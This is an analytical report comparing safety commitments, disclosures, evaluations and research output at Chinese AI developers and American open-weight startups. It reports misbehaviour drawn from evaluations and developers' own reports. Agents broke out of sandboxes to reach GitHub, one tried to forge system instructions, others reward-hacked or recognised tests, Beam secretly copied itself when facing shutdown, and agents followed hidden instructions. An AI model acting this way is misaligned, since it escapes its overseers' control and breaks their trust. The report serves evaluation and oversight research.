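Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed the industry commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix weaknesses. An update in July 2025 added the promise about misuse in frontier fields, and five more companies signed. The Seoul commitments require companies to set thresholds and publish a framework, but the passages that Zhang and colleagues quote contain no thresholds and no duty to publish a framework.

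Chinese developers that want to write a fuller policy could start from a domestic template instead of an American one. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

### How much the companies publish

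SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, counted 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including all four startups, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models. For nine of those, the result was available by launch.

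The method makes the share look low because, as Arab48 explains, SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its main model and also released it in five smaller sizes would get credit for one release out of six. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages and acknowledged that the companies may have run tests in private. It gave no comparable figure for American developers.

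It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattack, biology and loss of control. The largest American developers have frameworks that call for such tests, and they publish many of the results in their system cards.

### Zhipu's survey answers and security reviews

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but has not published the framework it promised. A lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July it was worth about $65 billion, more than twice Mistral's valuation in September, though its 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

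Zhipu was the only smaller developer to answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond. When asked whether it had a whistleblowing policy covering staff who work on frontier AI, Zhipu chose "No changes since last year", which let it skip the other questions on the subject. In its December 2025 edition, the institute had named whistleblowing policies among the major gaps at Zhipu and four other companies.

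The institute's reviewers also gave Zhipu some credit for its dedicated safety team, its incident response arrangements, and its measures against threats from models used inside the company. They considered it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

Zhipu carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This was a practical safeguard because it gave the organisations a chance to fix the flaws before anyone could download the model.

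Zhipu also published on its website a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said that all of them were already public. It later removed the list and announced that future findings would appear in state databases. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, takes this as a sign that the government can close a disclosure channel even when a company wants to use it. Colville is an analyst at ASPI, an Australian think tank that receives defence ministry funding and is often critical of Beijing.

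### DeepSeek's R1 paper and later disclosures

DeepSeek made no promise at Seoul, but it has published information about its models' dangers. In September 2025, Nature published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek judged the model's safety to be moderate without the company's risk controls, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when those controls screened the conversation.

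In the same paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content and that stronger reasoning made the resulting plans more workable. It also acknowledged that users could retrain the public model and weaken its protections. Other companies set thresholds because of these concerns, but DeepSeek did not set any.

DeepSeek says in a public document on its training methods that it runs safety evaluations and attacks its own models to find weaknesses. It has also tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, according to Zhang and colleagues, but did not publish the results.

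DeepSeek's technical papers from 2026, the year it released V4, also describe bad behaviour during training. Colville compared what Chinese developers disclosed about reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. Zhipu, Xiaomi and DeepSeek all reported that AI agents used the network access in their sandboxes (closed test environments) to look for answers outside.

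DeepSeek gave the most detail. After the company denied its model access to the code-sharing site GitHub, the model reached it through other channels. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Developers rarely volunteer reports of failures like these, and other companies can use them to build better test environments. But the reports don't replace a dangerous-capability evaluation, because they describe what a model happened to do, not the most harm it could cause.

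In October 2026, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used one of DeepSeek's models to attack organisations in 14 countries. The next month, a DeepSeek researcher told a conference in Wuzhen that open release could amplify safety problems, and that the company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' abilities.

### Moonshot's data filtering and MiniMax's silence

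Moonshot, which also did not join the Seoul commitments, released Kimi K3 on its own service in July 2026. It later published the weights and a technical report, with a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot disclosed that K3 had sometimes crashed the company's systems during training because more capable agents "explore more aggressively".

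It did not mention that K3 also tends to leave its test environment in search of answers. Frontier Security, an American startup, found this in August when it tested K3 in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to some websites. The model went straight to GitHub. Ding and Anderson also report that K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute but did not try to attack other companies' websites.

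Moonshot did more to reduce the danger of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed dangerous hacking material from the training data, which lowered the model's cyber ability by 9.5 percentage points, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. K3.1 Pro still scored 81 on Moonshot's own cyber benchmark, up from 33 for its predecessor. Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had also made the model better at hacking.

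Artificial Analysis then gave K3.1 Pro the highest cyber score of any open-weight model and found that it refused none of the questions on safety grounds. Ding and Anderson include it among recent Chinese models with reduced offensive abilities. Its abilities are reduced only relative to what Moonshot could have built without the filtering, because K3.1 Pro is far more capable than K3.

Moonshot published the weights on 5 November 2026 anyway. It argued, much as Mistral does, that defenders everywhere should have these tools, rather than only a few companies. The argument is weaker for K3.1 Pro than it was for Mistral's Large 4, because Large 4 trailed other open models that attackers could already download.

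MiniMax joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, but METR found no safety framework from it that December. Colville calls it the most opaque of the Chinese developers he compared. In blog posts about its M2 and M3 models, MiniMax disclosed reward hacking in mathematical proofs and realistic chatbots. It did not say whether its models had also tried to leave their sandboxes.

The American and British government testers do not appear to have published an assessment of a MiniMax model either. MiniMax made the same promise as Zhipu, but outsiders have much less evidence to judge its safety work by.

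### Government tests and the testers' interests

CAISI has tested Chinese models more often than most outside bodies have, but it is not neutral. It is part of the US Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate models from China. When CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

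In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made the same argument, comparing the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment and calling for an American alternative. Its joint report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. Zhipu denies having military ties.

In the 2025 study, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole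 login details.

Zhipu did better the following summer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It resisted attacks tailored to it better than other open-weight models did, but less well than closed American ones.

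GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the testers framed the request. When they stated no malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks that required an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. Zhipu had published no safeguard results for comparison.

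These safeguard tests did not compare the companies on equal terms. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, while it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their public filters. The results fairly reflect what a person who downloads GLM-5.2 can do with it, but Zhipu's own service may have more safeguards. CAISI also didn't try to remove the model's refusal training, so an attacker with the weights could probably get more help than the testers did.

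CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers. In an April 2026 test, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. It estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own tests suggested only two. The test did not cover V4's safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no role in promoting American industry, though it works closely with CAISI. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

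They concluded that the two models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards barely slowed the testers. V4-Pro refused some tasks but usually complied after a few more attempts.

A full run of the network attack cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore try about 70 times with V4-Pro for the price of one run with Opus, which partly makes up for V4-Pro's lower ability.

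The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

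K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no defenders and a way in that was built on purpose, so the successful run suggests a danger to small, poorly protected companies, not to a well-defended bank. The testers called their results preliminary. They had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the results compare the models' abilities, not how easily the public could misuse them.

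A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, reported that several Chinese models recognise tests and scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 60% for this awareness, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The figure needs independent confirmation. American models also recognise tests.

### Is obeying the law a safety strategy?

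Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba for relying on the government to handle severe risks. They called deferring entirely to official guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. They attributed the companies' ratings largely to China's rules rather than to the companies' own safety leadership. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing, so the panel was not entirely Western, but the Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

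Binding rules are arguably better than voluntary documents, which companies can change themselves. xAI removed the numerical limits from its framework, and four of the largest companies weakened or dropped promises to pause. A Chinese developer cannot rewrite the Interim Measures or lawfully skip the assessment before a public launch. For political content, discrimination and personal rights, the Chinese system is therefore probably harder to evade than a company's own policy.

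That advantage disappears where the law sets no requirement. A developer can obey every binding rule on model content without deciding what it would do if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Filing an assessment with a regulator also gives foreign users little information, although many of the people who download the weights of Chinese models live abroad.

Beijing may soon extend its AI rules to one severe risk, cyberattacks. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Alibaba has since released its latest flagship model without publishing the weights, and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model.

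Ding and Anderson connect these changes, and Moonshot's data filtering, to the proposal. The link is weaker for Moonshot, which released K3.1 Pro only weeks after the draft appeared and had probably chosen its training data earlier. The ministry may also have aims other than safety. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told the reporters that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets.

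Chinese institutions already run some of the tests that a stricter law would need. In 2025, CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, examined 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. It was concerned partly about how often people without professional skills could use a model to produce complete attack code. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT has since begun a new round of tests and works with the industry alliance to persuade companies to take part.

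Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators go further by requiring tests for catastrophic risks and making frontier developers maintain safety frameworks. DeepSeek and Moonshot could reasonably say that nobody has yet asked them to do these things, but Zhipu and MiniMax already promised a framework when they signed the Seoul commitments.

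## Safety tests and misuse rules in startups' published documents

Chinese developers supply many of the strongest open-weight models but publish few safety results for them. Two American startups, neither of which had signed the Seoul commitments, entered the same market in 2026. Thinking Machines released Inkling in July and Reflection AI released Beam in October, and each explained why it considered its weights safe to publish.

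### Five questions about a release

*Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) spends about 40 pages on safety. The company had grown from roughly 60 people to 230 in a year, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, and was spending about $150 million a month on rented computing. *Inkling Model Card* (2026), from Thinking Machines, the company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has a safety section of only a few paragraphs. Thinking Machines gave its reasons for the release separately in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

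For comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an Anthropic system card of that year. Anthropic described how it set up each test and which human scores it used for comparison. It also gave the results that would rule a danger in or out. The table sets that card beside the two startups' documents and Mistral's account of Large 4:

| Question | Anthropic (2025) | Beam | Inkling | Mistral Large 4 |
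|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangerous abilities did the company test? | Biology, among others | Biology, chemistry, cyber, loss of control | The same four, plus nuclear and radiological | Cyber |
| Did it publish the scores? | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| How did it draw out full ability? | Tools, long reasoning, versions without refusals | Tools, long reasoning, repeated attempts; removal of refusals not stated | Retrained the model not to refuse | Gave partners a version with limited moderation |
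| Did outsiders test before release? | Yes | Gray Swan, Irregular and others | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI, Apollo Research | Security firms and state bodies |
| Did it test safeguards? | Yes | Yes, at length | Yes | Yes, for cyber requests |
| How did results bear on release? | Compared with set limits | "Limited" rating in four areas | No material risk added to existing open models | Adjusted safeguards; announced the release date before testing ended |

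SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had published a full set of dangerous-capability tests with a frontier text model. This finding covers Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. xAI reported tests for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks in its model card for Grok 4.20, so a smaller developer can publish such tests for a closed model too.

### Beam's biology results

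Reflection gave Beam and 12 other open-weight models four knowledge tests written by SecureBio. On three of the tests, a model earns credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones.

| Test | Human expert reference | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 8th |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 37.9% | 8th |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | Joint 3rd |
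| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 1st |

Beam outscored the experts on all four tests and almost doubled their score on the pathogen test. Reflection still rated the biological risk "Limited", the rating it required for release. This rating means that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence compared with similar open-weight models. Four rivals scored within one percentage point of Beam on the pathogen test, so by that standard Beam added almost nothing to the risk.

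Answering questions is also easier than doing laboratory work, so Reflection ran a small uplift trial. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. An expert graded the plans against a 14-point list.

The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

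That conclusion goes further than the data allow. If none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence), and one Kimi user did much better than the rest. Reflection also had no internet-only group, so the trial compares Beam with Kimi K3 but cannot measure how much either one helps. Cohere criticized the lack of such comparisons in existing research when it explained why its framework leaves out biological weapons. Still, few startups have published a trial of this kind, and Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

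### Attacks on Beam's safeguards and its behaviour under shutdown

Gray Swan, a security company, attacked Beam with an automated tester that could make up to 200 attempts at each goal. The tester succeeded in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, but eventually found a method that worked in most of the others, including cyber. The scenario counts are hard to check because the report gives 50 each for biology and chemistry but lists categories that add up to 150.

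Irregular, another outside tester, found that Beam solved 43% to 60% of individual hacking tasks, depending on the type, and completed none of the realistic multi-step attacks. Reflection acknowledges that its own test software was not tuned for hacking and that better software could raise the scores, and a determined attacker would presumably do that tuning.

For the loss-of-control tests in its report, Reflection put Beam in 16 simulated work situations where it could weaken human control, though the task did not require it. Beam never resisted shutdown or disabled oversight in the situations designed to test for those behaviors. But in about 30% of the valid trials on "unauthorized persistence", it kept itself going beyond its permitted limits.

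All of those cases came from one of three situations, in which Beam learned that it would be shut down before finishing a job. This implies that in most runs of that situation, Beam began copying itself to an outside workspace without disclosing it. In its written reasoning, Beam usually acknowledged that the copying was not allowed. In a separate test by Gray Swan, Beam left the permitted area of a hacking exercise in four of five runs when that was the only way to finish.

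Reflection also rated loss of control "Limited", reasoning that such behaviour was rare overall and aimed at completing the task rather than self-preservation. The motive matters less than Reflection suggests, because a copy running without permission is equally hard to stop whatever its motive. A better defence is that these were simulations, and that several rival models scored zero only because they did not notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Reflection deserves credit for publishing the result, which lets readers reach a different rating.

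The timing raises the same doubt as Mistral's release. On 6 October, Beam was still in final safety testing and Reflection was already planning to publish the weights that month, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). Reflection published them ten days later. Testing did change the model, because Reflection used failures from earlier attacks in further training, but there is no sign that it ever came close to delaying the release. The technical report is dated November, though an earlier version may have accompanied the weights.

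### The case for and against judging by marginal risk

Reflection and Thinking Machines both assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what is already available. The same reasoning counted in favour of Mistral's Large 4. This reasoning is sound for a single release.

The standard allows danger to grow over many releases. Suppose each company may publish a model 5% more capable than the best one available, because 5% is not a material difference. After ten releases, the best open model would be 63% more capable than at the start, and no company would have broken its rule. The least cautious developer also sets the baseline for everyone else. For example, Moonshot made Beam look safer by publishing Kimi K3.

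Thinking Machines says that showing a model does not push dangerous abilities beyond what already exists is important but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. The company accepts that its approach must change as its models near the frontier, and has promised a fuller framework with conditions for stopping. Neither company has yet published a fixed level of danger at which it would withhold a model even if it were no more dangerous than competitors' models.

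### Inkling's short card and its better test

Anyone may download Inkling's 975 billion weights. Yet in *Inkling*, a note written the day after the release, the programmer Willison (2026) called the model's card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

The only safety figures in the card come from two public benchmarks. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, which tests responses to dangerous requests, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's extra caution hurt Fable 5 on the benchmark's harmless requests, where it scored 55.1% and Inkling scored 95.9%. The other benchmark, StrongREJECT, barely distinguishes the models because all nine in the card scored between 98.0% and 99.8%.

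Thinking Machines says it tested Inkling for help with weapons, cyberattacks, deception and sabotage, and that outside testers found no meaningful increase in risk. It gives no scores for these tests, so readers have to accept its conclusion on trust. It acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies when a user disguises a harmful request as role-play, and advises developers to add their own filters.

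But Thinking Machines also retrained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and then repeated the weapons and hacking tests, which is the most important check for a model with open weights. The retrained versions offered no help beyond what other open models could already provide. Reflection's far longer safety chapter describes no such test, although anyone can retrain Beam the same way. Refusals could have hidden some of Beam's ability in the uplift trial and other tests, so an attacker with a retrained copy might get more help than Reflection measured.

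A fuller card therefore doesn't prove that the testing was better in every respect. The ideal release document would use Thinking Machines' method and publish the numbers, as Reflection did. OpenAI did both in 2025, when it published a study of its gpt-oss models retrained for biology and hacking.

Thinking Machines held back the weights of a second, smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) dates the release to 30 July, 15 days after Inkling's.

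### What rivals' tests reveal

Because the weights are public, competitors can fill in missing results. Reflection gave Inkling the virology test and measured 55.5%, slightly above Beam's score. It also ran its own safety tests on a dozen rivals. In the table, high figures are better in the first two columns and low figures in the last two:

| Model | Declined requests about biological weapons | Declined cyberattack requests | Carried out harmful tasks for a persistent user | Followed instructions hidden in its reading |
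|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 83.3% | 88.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Inkling | 63.5% | 80.2% | 37.0% | 43.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.0% | 67.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.7% | 65.2% | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.5% | 48.8% | 13.7% | 0.9% |

Beam was the best of these five models at declining harmful requests in conversation, but all three Chinese models did better than Beam when working as agents. This counts against simply ranking American models above Chinese ones. The results are also more credible because Reflection chose the tests and still published figures showing competitors outperforming Beam.

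Inkling was highly vulnerable to hidden instructions, but a short policy reduced the attack's success rate from 43.4% to 1.1%. Reflection added the policy to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to treat anything it read as information, not as orders. However, Reflection used only one fixed attack, and an attacker who knew about the policy could write a more effective one.

A model's score can vary greatly depending on the test. Kimi K3 declined 67% of harmful cyber requests in Reflection's test and 94% in Mistral's, while GLM-5.3 declined 65% and 87%, respectively. Reflection's test uses conversations from three outside suppliers. About half of the conversations include attempts to get around safeguards, and some requests have an ambiguous purpose, which probably explains much of the gap. Mistral and Reflection each claim that their own model has the highest refusal rate among the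 open models they compared, both for cyber requests and for harmful requests in general, but neither included the other's model.

Beam's scores depend on who wrote the questions. It declined 83.3% of harmful biology requests in Reflection's test but only 64.6% in SecureBio's, which also includes legitimate research that others could exploit. A reader who saw only the first figure would overestimate the safeguard.

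Developers could make safety results easier to compare by running the same tests on several models in the same way. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes running 88 chat safety tasks on six of the institute's models, one of its earlier models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The institute also tested its model family on 311 tasks for agents.

### What a missing result can mean

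When a model card has no result for a dangerous ability, the company may never have run the test, may have run it and kept the result private, or may have decided that a weaker model did not need it. Readers cannot tell which, though these explanations imply very different things about the company.

A company that publishes no test results may still have run the tests. DeepSeek, for example, tested its models on self-copying and cyberattacks but kept the results private. Thinking Machines publishes its conclusions but not its scores. A company can have a good reason to withhold detailed results, because they may show attackers which model to choose and which methods work. It could also withhold them because they are commercially embarrassing.

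In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for classifying content, without repeating its worst-case test of the original gpt-oss models. It explained that the earlier findings still applied because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. A startup with a model well behind the frontier could avoid ambiguity about a missing test with a similar two-sentence explanation. This would cost far less than the test, so a small budget is a poor reason to omit it.

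### Stanford's transparency index

Companies disclose more than model cards. In December 2025, a Stanford-led team published a new edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover how a company builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
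| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

The average fell from 58 to about 41, but much of the fall came from a change in which companies were scored. Several open developers with high scores dropped out, and four new companies scored poorly. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from 55 to 49. The researchers also changed many of the indicators, so even that decline may not mean that companies disclosed less.

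Company size is only weakly related to the scores. The six smaller companies (Writer, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) average 36, while the seven larger ones average 45, or 36 without IBM. But Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell to businesses, were not competing at the frontier, and Midjourney is best known for images. Among companies close to the frontier, the smaller ones disclosed less. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI average 21, compared with 38 for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta.

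Mistral's 18 points also show that publishing weights does not make a company transparent. Users can run and study an open-weight model without learning what data its developer used or how people misuse it. A high score does not make a company safe, either. IBM leads the index by a wide margin, but METR did not count IBM's summary of existing governance as a safety framework.

### What usage policies forbid, and whom they bind

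Mistral's usage policy bans uses including illegal activity, child sexual abuse material and the promotion of violence or hatred. Cohere bans similar uses. People who download the weights of its Command A model, which it published in March 2025, agree to both a non-commercial licence and an acceptable use policy.

Reflection and Thinking Machines chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use and retraining. Reflection has a separate policy of prohibited uses, with a section on child safety. In its model card, Thinking Machines advises against using Inkling for medical, legal or safety-critical decisions without further training, checks and human oversight. DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for the V3 model's weights banned military use and several other purposes, but a month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no list of banned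 uses.

A developer that runs a model on its own service can look for suspicious patterns, block requests and close accounts. Thinking Machines can do this on Tinker, which lets customers retrain a model without receiving the weights. The company presents such services as a useful stage before open release, because it can still revoke access if customers misuse the model. Researchers get much of the freedom of open weights but depend on the company.

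Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer usually learns of misuse only if somebody reports it. Reflection provides an email address for reports, but after receiving one it would still need to identify the user and find a legal basis for acting. Someone who accepted only the Apache licence may not be bound by a separate usage policy. Cohere is in a stronger legal position with Command A because its rules are part of the terms for the weights, but a lawsuit is too slow to stop an attack.

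Usage policies work best against careless or questionable uses by legitimate organisations with something to lose. A bank's lawyers, for example, may refuse to approve a use that a licence forbids, and a cloud provider can remove a customer who breaks the provider's terms. The policies are least effective against the severe misuse that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

### Who reports misuse

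OpenAI has published regular reports since 2024 on accounts it has closed for scams, hacking and covert propaganda. Anthropic began publishing similar reports in 2025. That November, it described a spying campaign in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Such reports help other companies recognise the same methods and give governments evidence of how criminals use AI.

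Mistral, Cohere, Reflection, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek appear to have published no comparable series. Developers of open models have a partial excuse, because they can't see what people do with downloaded copies. An outside security firm, CrowdStrike, described the misuse in the DeepSeek attacks across 14 countries.

The excuse does not cover the services these companies run themselves. Mistral and Cohere already look for abuse there, and either could publish a yearly count of the accounts it closed and the reasons. A likely deterrent is the bad publicity that comes with reporting misuse, when a company that publishes nothing can appear to have none.

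## Safety staff and published safety research

Running tests, writing model cards and investigating misuse all take staff, so the number of people who work on safety should be a good indicator of a developer's effort. Few developers disclose that number, so outsiders have to estimate it from team names, job titles, vacancies and published papers, all of which can be misleading.

### What companies disclose about their teams

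For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to list the teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, with each team's purpose and approximate number of full-time technical staff. Zhipu reported a Safety Center with "10+" people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but didn't give staff numbers. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, on subjects from dangerous-capability evaluations to "anti-scheming" (stopping models from secretly pursuing their own aims).

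Zhipu was therefore more open about its safety staff than companies many times its size. However, it described the center's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers, and did not mention longer-term research. It also gave the number of people only as "10+", which sets a minimum but no upper limit.

Team names don't show how many people work in each team or when they leave. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #190*, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 without a good explanation. Those firings would not change a list of OpenAI's teams. Some companies also spread safety work across product teams, as Musk says xAI does, so they may have no separate safety team to list.

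Searching LinkedIn for job titles produces different errors. A search for "safety" or "alignment" misses a research engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities, and it may include content moderators. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a startup founded to build safe AI, discourages its staff from mentioning the company on LinkedIn, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. A search could therefore find almost no safety staff at SSI, even though the company says it works on little besides safe AI.

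A company's job vacancies show whom it hopes to hire rather than whom it already employs. One advertisement can cover several posts or stay online after the company has filled them, and a sudden increase in advertisements may only mean that people have left.

Mistral and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and its index does not cover Cohere, Thinking Machines or SSI. Comparing safety staff across these companies would therefore be mostly guesswork.

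### Counting papers

Papers are easier to count because they are public. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch compiled a list of company research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned models. It includes work on interpretability (finding out how a model produces its answers), scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check) and dangerous-capability evaluations. His data run to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute extended the list to 31 May 2026 and added xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Mistral:

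| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four smaller developers have no entries on the list, which excludes model cards, papers on hallucinations and research that is mainly about capabilities. The list does not count the safety tests in DeepSeek's Nature paper on R1, and it would probably not count Reflection's uplift trial either, because the trial appeared in a technical report on a model.

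Credit for joint work is also hard to assign. Stein-Perlman's original list mostly left out collaborations, which matters for a company like Zhipu that grew out of Tsinghua University and still has close academic ties. Leaving them out also excludes some of the large companies' work. From 2019 to mid-2026, the three main machine-learning conferences accepted 107 safety papers with at least one Google DeepMind author, but Google DeepMind led only 42 of them. OpenAI researchers appear on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, so Anthropic falls from first place to third by this count. An AI model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the counts exclude reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

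An older survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* by the American think tank IAPS, found 61 technical safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from between January 2022 and July 2024. IAPS searched titles for keywords and checked the companies' websites, so it could have missed a paper with an unusual title that the company hadn't linked to. The survey didn't cover any smaller developers.

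All of these counts also weight minor and major papers equally. They show that Anthropic publishes far more research on extreme risks than Mistral does, but they are not precise enough to rank Anthropic against Google DeepMind.

### Papers per hundred staff

Because a company with 50 employees cannot be expected to publish as much as one with 5,000, the fairest comparison would be safety papers per hundred research staff. The public figures are not enough to make this comparison between two small companies and a large one. The institute counts papers for Mistral and DeepSeek but does not say how many research staff they have. The headcounts available for Cohere and SSI cover all employees, and there is no matching count of their papers. A company with no papers has a rate of zero whatever its size, so the main question is whether the count is correct.

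Based on Pasricha's total headcounts for late 2023 and the institute's paper counts for that year, Anthropic published roughly 2.3 safety papers per hundred employees (7 papers, 300 people) and OpenAI roughly 0.3 (2 papers, 770 people). Cohere, with 275 people, would have published about six papers at Anthropic's rate and fewer than one at OpenAI's.

The same calculation for 2026 shows that total headcount can be misleading. Mint reported that Anthropic's prospectus gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months. Since the company took in $33 billion in nine months, it must have had at least 5,000 employees. Eight papers in five months is about 19 a year, or 0.4 per hundred employees with a headcount of 5,000.

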